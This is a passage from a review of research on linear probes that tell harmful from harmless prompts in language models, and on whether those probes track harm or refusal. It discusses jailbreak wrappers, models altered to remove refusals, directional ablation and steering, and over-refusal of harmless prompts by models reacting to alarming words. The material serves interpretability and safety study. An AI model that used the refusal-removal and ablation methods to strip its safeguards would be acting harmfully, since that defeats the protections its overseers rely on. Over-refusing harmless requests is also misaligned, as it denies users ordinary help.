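They also included two kinds of difficult example. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless requests that still contained the harmful text, for example by asking "How many words are in the following text:" and then quoting the original prompt. A probe that only detected dangerous words would flag these harmless requests too.

The test data came from other sources, namely OR-Bench, AdvBench and an internal collection of chat prompts. It also included jailbreaks and harmless wrappers that had not appeared in training, such as requests to repeat the text in capitals or to find synonyms for its key words. The linear probe was trained on 4,046 prompts and had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the 3,850 test prompts.

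This is the strongest published result for transfer, and it suggests that training on harmless prompts with harmful wording can help a great deal. It is not directly comparable with Tsatsos's 0.669–0.840 on OR-Bench, because Tsatsos took both the harmful and the harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The DeepMind test mixed several sources, and differences between them might have made it easier. The team did not report a text-only baseline or a separate score for OR-Bench. Three of the wrappers are instructions to do something with the original text, and the fourth puts that text in a numbered list of instructions, along with an instruction to ignore it. A probe could learn to recognise these forms. A test on ordinary requests with alarming words and no wrapper would rule that out.

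Probes that used only a few of the autoencoder's features did worse. The best single feature could not fit even the training data, and probes with about 20 features fit it but transferred less well than the ordinary linear probe. The team suggests that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones.

### When the model also reacts to single words

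A probe may score a harmless prompt high because the model itself reacts to alarming words. The experiments so far treat such a score as the probe's mistake. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how eight instruction-tuned models from four families react to such words. They took 130 harmful prompts that all the models had answered at least some of the time and added one unrelated harm word to each. Adding the word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate chat, the larger models could usually identify the word that did not belong, but adding it still made them refuse more often.

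To find out what the words did to the activations, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harm word with a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each of the 2,304 combinations, they computed

shift = activation with the harm word − activation with the neutral word

using the last two tokens before the model's reply. Subtracting cancels the effect of adding a word at all. They then averaged the shifts to get a single direction for each model. In Qwen3.5-4B, where they studied the shifts in most detail, the part common to all combinations was about twice as large as the part that depended on which word they had added. Different harm words therefore had broadly similar effects.

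The direction also predicted behaviour on prompts and words that were not used to compute it. The further an added word moved the activation along the direction, the more refusals tended to rise, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.77 across the eight models. In every model, the direction predicted this rise better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions did. Subtracting the direction from the activations undid between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusals, so the direction helps cause the change in behaviour.

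An added word can also change what the prompt appears to ask for. When Zhang and colleagues added ten especially provocative words to harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-4B treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all of its refusals. Such a refusal may be a reasonable response to a strange request rather than a reaction to the word alone.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The team took harmless Hard-1K prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. However, a separate language model judged that only 61% of the new prompts still made the same request. On those prompts, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, so wording still had an effect when the request stayed the same, but a smaller one than the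 first figures suggest.

A probe that misclassifies harmless prompts because they contain alarming words may still accurately reflect how the model processes them. Suppose adding "bomb" to a harmless prompt raises both the probe's score and the model's refusal rate. Retraining the probe to ignore the word might make it better at detecting harmful prompts but worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

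We can check this for a particular probe by adding harm words and neutral words to the same prompts and comparing the changes in the probe's score with the changes in the model's behaviour. If the score rises on prompts where the behaviour stays the same, the probe is more sensitive to words than the model is. If the score and the behaviour change together across many prompts, the false alarms probably reflect something in the model. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so we can't tell which applies to the false alarms on OR-Bench.

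A direction that is sensitive to particular words can also be sensitive to context. Zhang and colleagues computed their direction entirely from added words, yet it separated safe XSTest prompts containing "kill" from unsafe ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998. But they measured refusal, and models usually refuse the unsafe prompts and answer the safe ones. The direction might therefore track how harmful the model represents the request to be, or only how likely the model is to refuse it.

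## Testing prompts where harm and refusal disagree

Like Zhang and colleagues' results, most results on instruction-tuned models don't establish whether a direction tracks the prompt's harmfulness or the model's upcoming refusal. Safety training uses harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The better this training works, the fewer harmful prompts the model answers or harmless prompts it refuses. Such prompts are even rarer in the usual benchmarks, because models refuse AdvBench's blunt instructions very reliably and almost never refuse Alpaca's.

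To tell the two apart, we need the exceptions, which are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose we give a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and it responds as follows.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 93 | 7 |
| Harmless prompts | 3 | 97 |

As with Zheng and colleagues' llama-2-chat figures, a probe that detects only refusal does well on the harm labels. Here it gets 93 + 97 = 190 of the 200 prompts right, or 95%. A probe that tracks harmfulness but makes random mistakes on 5% of prompts in every cell is also about 95% accurate. But on the ten prompts where harm and refusal disagree, the refusal probe gets all ten wrong, while the harm probe gets nine or ten right.

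Ten prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, so researchers look for more of the rare kinds. With 50 prompts in each cell, the refusal probe's accuracy falls to 50% and the harm probe's stays at 95%.

A real probe may respond to both properties. We can estimate how much each contributes from the average score in each cell:

effect of harm = ½ × [(refused harmful − refused harmless) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)]

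effect of refusal = ½ × [(refused harmful − answered harmful) + (refused harmless − answered harmless)]

If the averages are 5 for refused harmful prompts, 3 for answered harmful ones, 2 for refused harmless ones and 0 for answered harmless ones, then harm adds 3 points and refusal adds 2. In the standard experiment, almost all the harmful prompts are refused and almost all the harmless ones are answered, so researchers find a difference of about 5 and attribute all of it to harm. A difference-of-means direction fitted to those two groups also contains both effects.

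Models also refuse some prompts more often than others. A model might refuse a harmful prompt every time and a harmless prompt six times out of ten, and both would count as refused. A probe that tracked only the probability of refusal would then rank the harmful prompt higher, even though both were refused. To avoid this, we can sample several replies to each prompt and compare harmful and harmless prompts with similar refusal rates.

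Small labelling errors matter more in this design than in the standard one. If an automatic method mistakes three of the 97 answers to harmless prompts for refusals, the cell for refused harmless prompts grows from three to six, and half of it is wrong. A few harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful would similarly contaminate the cell for answered harmful prompts, because the model would answer them.

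Prompts where harm and refusal disagree also tend to be unusual. Models often refuse harmless requests because the wording is alarming, and may answer harmful ones because the wording is mild. A probe that gives high scores to refused harmless prompts could therefore be responding to the wording or to the coming refusal. One way to separate these explanations is to tell the model to decline all questions about cooking. The model then refuses "How do I make a cake?", which is harmless and doesn't sound alarming, so a high score would suggest that the probe is responding to refusal.

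### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported the best-known experiment with this design in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and sorted instructions without jailbreaks into the four groups.

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction (the question mark in "How do I make a cake?") and at the last token of the whole input, which belongs to the chat template. Activations at both positions can contain information from the entire request. The team chose these positions because the models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggests that the decision to refuse forms at those template tokens, at least in some cases. But an input without them is also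 unlike the inputs used in safety training, and that alone might weaken refusal.

For each layer and position, the team found the centres of two groups, the refused harmful prompts and the answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre the disagreeing prompts were closer to. Using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, we can write this as

score = similarity to the refused harmful centre − similarity to the answered harmless centre

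A positive score means that a prompt is closer to the refused harmful group. The disagreeing prompts are not used to set the centres, so the two explanations make opposite predictions about them.

| | Closer centre if activations track harm | Closer centre if they track refusal | Result at the last instruction token | Result at the last token of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful prompts | refused harmful | answered harmless | refused harmful | answered harmless |
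| Refused harmless prompts | answered harmless | refused harmful | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Both disagreeing groups tended to fall on the side that matched their harm label at the last instruction token, but on the side that matched the model's response at the last token of the input. The team also tried neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 were the three tokens before the last instruction token and all the template tokens after it. Averaged over the middle layers, both groups fell on the side of their harm labels in every model only at the last instruction token.

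A signal that the model is about to refuse can't explain the result at the last instruction token. A detector of alarming words can't easily explain it either. Refused harmless prompts usually sound harmful, and if these did, they should have been closer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts. Some other difference in how the harmful and harmless prompts were written could still explain the result.

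Zhao and colleagues point out a second explanation for the result at the last token of the input: the model may have misclassified these prompts. Suppose it classifies "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" as harmless and answers for that reason. The activation at the last token would then represent harmfulness as the model classifies it, and would match the response while contradicting our label. The two-by-two design cannot separate refusal from the model's own mistaken classification, because the harm labels come from people.

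### Jailbreaks and fine-tuned models

Jailbreaks are another source of harmful prompts that models answer. On these prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that the score at the last token of the input was generally negative, which indicates an answer rather than a refusal, while the score at the last instruction token stayed high for some types of jailbreak. They describe the scores as the model's "beliefs" about refusal and harmfulness. The scores measure only how close an activation is to two centres, so calling them "beliefs" is already an interpretation.

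Zhao and colleagues used the last-instruction-token score to build a detector, Latent Guard. It caught 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier. All of these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. However, they also found that Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising harmless prompts that the models had refused, so it wasn't simply flagging every prompt that looked suspicious.

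Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged, as we would expect if it does not depend on the reply. But they write on their project page that the fine-tuning also had minimal impact on the refusal signal, even though it reversed the models' refusals. That fits less well with the idea that the last token of the input tracks what the model is about to do. The refusal signal may instead feed into a decision that later computation can override.

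### How similar the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the last instruction token, and compared it with the refusal direction, which earlier work had found at the end of the input. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so moving an activation ten units along one direction moves it only about one unit along the other. The directions are still somewhat related, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value.

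A low similarity between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence that they encode different properties, because they come from different tokens. Attention multiplies the information it moves between tokens by a learned matrix, which can change the information's direction. The same judgement of harm could therefore lie along one direction at the question mark and a nearly perpendicular one at the end of the template. To check for this, we could compute a direction at each token for something unrelated to safety, such as whether a request concerns cooking or sport. If those two directions also had a cosine near 0.1, we would attribute the low similarity to the change of token rather than to a difference between harm and refusal.

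The similarity also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. The cosine peaked around layer 12 and then fell, and the directions were furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. A single figure such as 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without the layer. Many studies of harmfulness use a middle layer, where the two directions are most alike in this model.

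### The reply inversion task

Steering is a more direct way to tell the directions apart, but in an ordinary chat, adding either one makes all three models refuse harmless instructions. The harmfulness direction may make a request seem harmful, which then leads the model to refuse it, or both directions may simply trigger refusals.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the correct answer for a harmful request is affirmative. Each prompt described what a user wanted, then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." To identify a request as harmful, the model has to begin with "Certainly", a word that would normally begin a helpful reply.

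| What the user wants | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" |

They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how harmful the model judges a request to be, whereas the refusal direction produces refusal text without changing that judgement.

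The claim about the refusal direction goes further than the evidence. "No" is the correct answer for the cake, but it is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The bomb example shows that adding the refusal direction can produce "No" even when that answer is wrong. If steering makes "No" more likely whatever the request, an unchanged "No" for the cake is weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

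A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the log-probability of "Certainly" minus that of "No" starts at −3 for the cake. Refusal steering might add 2 by making the model judge the cake more harmful, and subtract 4 by favouring the word "No". The difference is then −5, so the model still answers "No" even though its judgement has moved towards harm.

A reader argued online that a true refusal would mean declining to answer rather than answering "No". The team confirmed that the "refusal rate" they had plotted for this task was the rate of "No" answers. They described the direction's effect as fairly shallow because it directly elicits words the model has learned to use when refusing. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give an answer similar to "No".

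The experiment still shows that the directions do different things. If the refusal direction mainly made requests seem more harmful, adding it should have moved the answer about the cake towards "Certainly", as adding the harmfulness direction did. But the experiment can't establish that refusal steering has no effect on the judgement of harm.

### Does harm steering simply favour "Certainly"?

The same doubt applies to the harmfulness direction. If it made the word "Certainly" more likely, adding it would produce "Certainly" for the cake and subtracting it could produce "No" for the bomb, which are the results in the table.

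But the ordinary chats count against this explanation. In those chats, a direction that favoured "Certainly" should make the model more willing to help, but the harmfulness direction made it refuse. Of the two explanations, only a change in perceived harm accounts for the results of both experiments. Together, these results are the most convincing part of Zhao and colleagues' case, though the comparison assumes that the steering was similar in both experiments.

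A more complicated effect could still produce both results. For example, the direction might make the model answer "Certainly" to any yes-or-no question and refuse any instruction. Asking a few more questions about the same harmless request would test this.

| Question about making a cake, to answer with "Certainly" or "No" | Answer without steering | Answer if steering raises perceived harm | Answer if steering favours "Certainly" |
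|---|---|---|---|
| Could this cause harm? | No | Certainly | Certainly |
| Is this harmless? | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Does this require a passport? | No | No | Certainly |

The team's question resembles only the one in the top row, which is the only question for which the two explanations predict the same answer. Zhao and colleagues report no control with unrelated questions in their online write-up or conference slides. Such gaps are common in steering research. Goyal and Daumé (2026) write in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers have widely studied whether steering works, but have studied much less whether it changes *only* the intended property, especially when other properties are closely related to it.

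A direction that made everything seem illegal, dangerous or disgusting could also make the model answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. To test for this, we could ask the model whether making a cake is illegal, and whether it is disgusting. If steering changed those answers as much as the answer about harm, "harmfulness direction" would be too specific a name.

We can easily fix the choice of answer words by having the model reply with "A" or "B" and randomizing which letter means "harmful" in each prompt. Neither letter typically begins a refusal or a helpful reply, and any preference for one letter would cancel out across prompts. This would also be a fairer test of the refusal direction. If adding that direction still did not raise the share of "harmful" answers, we would have much better reason to think that it does not change the model's judgement of harmfulness.

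Reporting changes in the log-probabilities would also help, because steering can change a model's judgement considerably without changing which answer is most likely. In the cake example, a shift from −3 to −1 would not show in the model's replies.

### The identity of the last token

The harmfulness direction also depends on activations at the instruction's last token, which varies between prompts. It might be a question mark, a full stop or a word such as "bomb", and the vector for that token is part of the activation. The chat template, however, ends in the same token for every prompt.

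Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, computed a harm direction at the last instruction token in one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variance in the prompts' scores, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

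Something similar could explain part of Zhao and colleagues' clustering. If the answered harmful prompts came from the same kinds of source as the refused ones, they probably had similar endings, which would place them close together. Refused harmless prompts might also share their endings with answered harmless ones. This effect would disappear at the end of the template, where the tokens are identical, and the clusters there could depend on whether the model is about to refuse. So similar endings could produce the contrast between the two positions even if the model doesn't represent harm separately from refusal.

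The steering results are harder to explain this way. Moving an activation closer to those of instructions that end in a word should not, by itself, make a model say that a cake could cause harm. The direction might contain information about both endings and harm. The clusters could then mostly reflect the endings, while the information about harm changes the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues also used larger models, and their prompts may have had more similar endings.

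We can check how much the last token matters by subtracting from each score the average score of all prompts with the same last token. Suppose that harmless prompts score 1 and harmful ones 2 when they end in a question mark, but 8 and 9 when they end in "house", so the ending accounts for nearly all the variation. If each ending has as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, the subtraction leaves −0.5 for harmless prompts and +0.5 for harmful ones, which preserves the difference due to harm. This works only for endings that occur in both classes. If every prompt ending in "bomb" is harmful, the subtraction also removes any real information about harm.

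A simpler precaution is to end every instruction with the same punctuation before recording the activations. This makes the last token identical, but that token can still attend to the word before it, so matching the last few words is also worthwhile.

### Where refused harmless prompts lie

Harmless prompts that a model refuses are hard to collect, and the position of their activations relative to those of other prompts can depend heavily on the task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied such refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They placed sensitive text inside ordinary tasks, for example by asking the model to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home into French. The main data contained 48 of these refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis.

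Maskey and colleagues recorded activations at the final token. At layer 12, the prompts clustered by task, and the refused harmless prompts lay inside the cluster for their own task, among prompts the model had answered. They measured the separation with silhouette scores, which approach 1 when groups are tight and far apart and are near 0 when they overlap. The score peaked at 0.45 for separating the tasks and at 0.17 for separating refused from answered prompts within a task.

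This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that refused harmless prompts at the last token of the input were closer to refused harmful ones. Both results could be correct if task differences are much larger than refusal differences. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation depends on the task and the second on refusal:

| Group | Activation |
|---|---|
| Answered translation requests | (10, 0) |
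| Refused translation requests | (10, 3) |
| Refused harmful instructions | (0, 5) |

The refused translation requests are 3 units from the answered ones and about 10.2 from the refused harmful instructions, so they clearly belong to the translation cluster. On the second coordinate alone, they are closer to the refused harmful instructions (2 units) than to the answered translations (3 units). Zhao and colleagues used plain instructions, which may have varied less consistently by task between their groups. This could explain why the studies' results differ, but the studies also used different models and measures.

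Maskey and colleagues also computed an over-refusal direction, from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones, and compared it with the direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. The cosine was 0.41 at layer 17. If the over-refusal direction contained only refusal, and the other contained the same refusal component plus a perpendicular harm component, then

cosine = refusal / √(refusal² + harm²) = 0.41

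This would make the harm component about 2.2 times as long as the refusal component. But noise from the small number of refusals would also lower the cosine, and the mixture of tasks might too. All 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, while 93 of the 157 answered harmless prompts came from three other tasks. If the averages pooled all the tasks, the over-refusal direction partly reflects this difference in tasks.

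Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts do seem to share a mechanism. When the team removed the direction for refusing harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 65% to 20% on harmful prompts and from 55% to 25% on harmless ones. An activation can therefore lie among the activations of answered prompts from the same task and still have a component that contributes to refusal.

Maskey and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish refused harmful prompts from refused harmless ones. The model refused both groups, so a probe that detects only refusal should do no better than chance, provided the model refuses both about equally firmly. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the earliest layers. They caution, however, that the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, so the probes may have relied on differences in wording. Comparing the probes with a text-only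 baseline could test this.

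## Testing models that do not refuse

Harmful prompts that models answer and harmless prompts that they refuse are scarce, and often unusual in other ways. Researchers can instead use the same prompts with a model that rarely refuses. If a probe only predicts refusal, it should separate harmful from harmless prompts much less well in such a model. Researchers have tested this with base models and with published instruction-tuned models that other developers had modified to remove refusals.

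Refusal rates show how large the drop should be. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, counting replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't". The instruction-tuned model refused 98% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The base model refused 21% and 1%. Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether the model is about to refuse, and nothing else. If we count ties as half,

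AUROC = ½ + ½ × (refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

This gives 0.99 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.60 for the base model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on the base model would have to use something else.

### Twelve models in three variants

Llorente-Saguer compared base, instruction-tuned and refusal-removed variants of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families. He fitted a new direction for each of the 12 models, again on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The test prompts came from three harmful sets (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench) and two harmless ones (Alpaca and the safe half of XSTest). Base models have no chat template, so he gave every model the bare prompt.

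The direction optimised for ranking had an average AUROC of 0.982. The table gives its AUROC for each model and, in brackets, the share of harmful prompts it detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.988 (83%) | 0.981 (72%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.979 (79%) | 0.974 (75%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 (82%) | 0.988 (86%) | 0.991 (89%) |
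| Gemma-3 | 0.970 (71%) | 0.981 (77%) | 0.980 (74%) |

Llorente-Saguer writes in summary that the refusal-removed models match the instruction-tuned ones to within 0.003. His figures for the two Qwen families show slightly larger drops, of 0.007 and 0.005, but both families still score far above 0.60.

When an AUROC is close to 1, a small drop can reflect a real loss of separation. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5, from 0.988 to 0.981 after refusal was removed. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the class averages were about 3.2 standard deviations apart before the removal and about 2.9 after, a reduction of about 8%. Refusal may contribute a little to the separation in that family, but most of the separation doesn't depend on it.

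There are two reasons for caution. Llorente-Saguer used the modified models as published and reports no refusal rates, so we don't know how often they still refuse. His main comparison also used activations from the prompt itself, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the end of the chat template. The prompt activations may therefore have contained little refusal signal even before the models were modified. Repeating the comparison at the last token of the template, which many studies use, would be a harder test. He fitted directions there only for the four instruction-tuned models.

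### Moving a direction between variants

Fitting a new direction for each variant shows that the information is still available, but not that the original probe used it. The probe fitted to the instruction-tuned model could have relied on refusal, and the one fitted to the refusal-removed model on some other difference. We can check this by applying the first direction to the second model without refitting it.

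Llorente-Saguer compared the AUROC of difference-of-means directions on instruction-tuned models and on versions modified to remove refusal. AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.963 in Qwen2.5 and by at most 0.005 in the other three families. The original directions therefore depended little on whatever the modification had removed.

He also applied each base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model. If the base model had never learned to refuse, its direction could not be a refusal detector. In three model families, the base and instruction-tuned directions were 17° to 39° apart, and the base direction's AUROC was within 0.010 of that of the instruction-tuned model's own direction. Tsatsos found similarly good transfer in larger models.

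Gemma-3 was the exception. The directions from its base and instruction-tuned models were 73° apart. On the instruction-tuned model, the base direction had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-tuned direction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base direction detected 18% of the harmful prompts, while the instruction-tuned direction detected 75%.

The AUROC stayed as high as 0.922, which is a little surprising because a direction 73° away keeps only about 29% of the distance between the class averages (cos 73° ≈ 0.29). If the scores had been as spread out as before, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.72. Prompts of the same class must therefore vary much less along the base direction, which partly makes up for the lost distance.

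Instruction tuning changed which direction best separated harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma-3, and Llorente-Saguer leaves open why this happened in only one model family. The separation itself was present both before and after tuning, since a direction fitted to either variant had an AUROC of at least 0.969. A drop in AUROC when a probe is transferred is therefore weak evidence that the probe depended on refusal, unless refitting also fails to recover the separation.

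### Two readings of the same activations

In the same paper, Llorente-Saguer also compared two directions within a single model, rather than across two variants. The four instruction-tuned models received prompts in their chat templates. One direction came from the largest value of each activation coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other from the activations at the last token of the template. At the same layer, the two directions were also about 73° apart on average.

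To see how this can happen, suppose there are two coordinates. The first responds to an alarming word where it occurs, and the second builds up by the end of the input.

| Prompt | First token | Second token | Last token | Largest value of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (7, 1) | (0, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the prompts is (0, 2) at the last token and (6, 2) for the largest values. These directions are about 72° apart, though they come from the same activations and labels. Each direction still ranks the harmful prompt first when applied to the other reading. Along (6, 2), for instance, the harmful prompt's last token scores 6 and the harmless prompt's scores 2. The real directions also worked when Llorente-Saguer swapped them, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00.

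He concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method, and not a unique feature that the model uses. The claim that the direction is specific to the method follows directly from his result. He also fitted the two directions differently, optimising one for ranking and computing the other as a difference of means, but this probably explains little of the angle between them. His test of removing one direction implies that two difference-of-means directions would still be roughly 63° to 79° apart.

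The second half is a warning about what probes can establish, and it doesn't show that the model has two separate features. One feature could appear along different directions at different tokens, and Llorente-Saguer says he can't tell from his measurements whether it does. The two directions also overlap more than unrelated ones would. Random directions averaged about 88° from his main harm direction.

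The direction at the last token of the template is what other researchers call the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer therefore takes the angle as support for Zhao and colleagues' claim that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The argument is weak because he computed both directions from harmful and harmless prompts, without using the models' replies.

### A moral-content probe that survives the loss of refusal

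In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured refusal and used an intervention to suppress it in three instruction-tuned models. Newly trained probes were as accurate as before.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after | Probe accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
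| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 100% |

The Llama result shows why refusal rates need measuring, since that model still refused nearly half of the harmful requests.

The probes in the last column detected moral content in text. They did not classify requests as harmful or harmless, so they do not provide exactly the evidence we want. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's example pairs, the "moral" text describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the other text describes a driver who merely slows down. A probe could get this pair right by detecting the good deed, without any information about harm. The probe was also 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints of Olmo 3 that Reblitz-Richardson examined, the earliest from 1,000 steps into pretraining, so the task is too easy to reveal a moderate loss of information.

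We also cannot assume that the model encodes moral content and harmfulness along the same directions. Reblitz-Richardson computed a separate harm direction from paired requests, such as one about planning to embezzle an employer's funds and one about planning to handle them honestly. In GPT-OSS-20B, this direction lay mostly outside the space spanned by the moral-content directions. The perfect accuracy therefore shows that moral content remained decodable after refusal was suppressed, but testing whether harmfulness did too would require a separate harm probe.

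The paper's main experiment is more relevant to harm. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, copied part of the activation from one into the model's run on the other, and measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction. A parallel measurement used a direction for moral judgement. The figures below are for Olmo 3, and each is a share of the effect of copying the whole activation.

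| Part copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Along 3 moral directions | 46% | 27% |
| Along 16 moral directions | 66% | 24% |
| Along the harm direction only | – | 33% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. The harm direction alone affected refusal at least as much as all 16 directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a perception of harm and not on the model's broader moral knowledge. If that is right, the harm signal is an input to refusal, and we would expect it to remain when refusal is gone.

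The evidence for this is still limited. The harm direction explains only about a third of the effect on refusal. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the main comparison between judgement and refusal includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to depend much more broadly on moral content.

### Base models that refuse

Base models are a cleaner test only if they don't refuse. Researchers used to assume they don't, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. The paper found that in a base model, harmful prompts already align with the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model, while harmless prompts do not. It inferred that safety training repurposes an existing representation. Later in 2024, according to Du and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that base models also refuse some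 harmful instructions.

How often base models refuse depends heavily on the prompt. In the online discussion *base llms refuse too*, one participant reports that Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly known training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When an introduction described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, although many of these refusals cited a lack of ability.

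Some base models have been deliberately trained on refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) turned the most harmful web pages in their training data into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. They added these and other safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all. The earlier they began, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful web text in the finished base model. They changed several kinds of data at once, so the refusals may not be the cause. Either way, safety training can affect a probe's results even in a base model.

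A low refusal rate does not rule out refusal prediction either. The earlier figure of 0.60 assumed that the probe detects only whether the model refuses, but activations might also encode the *probability* of refusal. Suppose a base model has a 10–30% chance of refusing each harmful prompt and less than a 2% chance of refusing each harmless one. It would answer most of the harmful prompts, but a probe for that probability would still rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, for an AUROC of 1.

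Du and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to that model's activations raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, so a direction fitted only to the prompts' labels can still be connected to refusal in a base model. The connection seems to change with further training. The same direction made the instruction-tuned model refuse only 8% of harmless prompts, while that model's own direction made it refuse 100%.

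We could sample many replies to each prompt and test the probe only on harmful and harmless prompts that the base model never refused, or refused equally often. If the probe still separated them, the probability of refusal would be unlikely to explain the separation.

### Why a probe for words would also survive

Finding separability in a model with no tendency to refuse would not rule out the other explanations. A probe that detects alarming words, or AdvBench's phrasing, should work about equally well in the base, instruction-tuned and refusal-removed variants, because they all receive the same text. BeaverTails and Alpaca were well separated even in the randomly initialised Olmo 3, which cannot refuse anything.

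Llorente-Saguer did not train a text-only classifier. His closest comparison was perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is under the model. It had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.67, so the directions probably don't just detect unusual text, but perplexity is a poor measure of which words a prompt contains. He also found high AUROC in early layers in three of the four model families, which is consistent with a probe that relies largely on vocabulary.

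Tsatsos's results on XSTest are more informative because his probes ran on base models and clearly beat the text-only classifiers. Neither word counts nor a fully trained refusal mechanism can therefore explain the result. He did not measure how often those base models refuse, so a weak tendency to refuse could still explain it. Repeating his test on refusal-removed models, and reporting refusal rates for every prompt, would largely settle whether such a tendency is responsible.

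## Steering and removing the direction

If a probe clearly beats a text-only baseline and works equally well in models that never refuse, the activations contain information related to harm. The model may not use that information, however. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes.

### The two interventions

Steering adds a direction *v* to an activation *h*:

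*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If *v* has length one,

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

For example, if an activation is *h* = (5, 0) and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), a probe that scores activations along *v* gives *h* a score of 3. Steering with α = 5 moves the activation to (8, 4), which scores 8. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0. Every activation scores 0 after ablation, so this probe can no longer separate any prompts.

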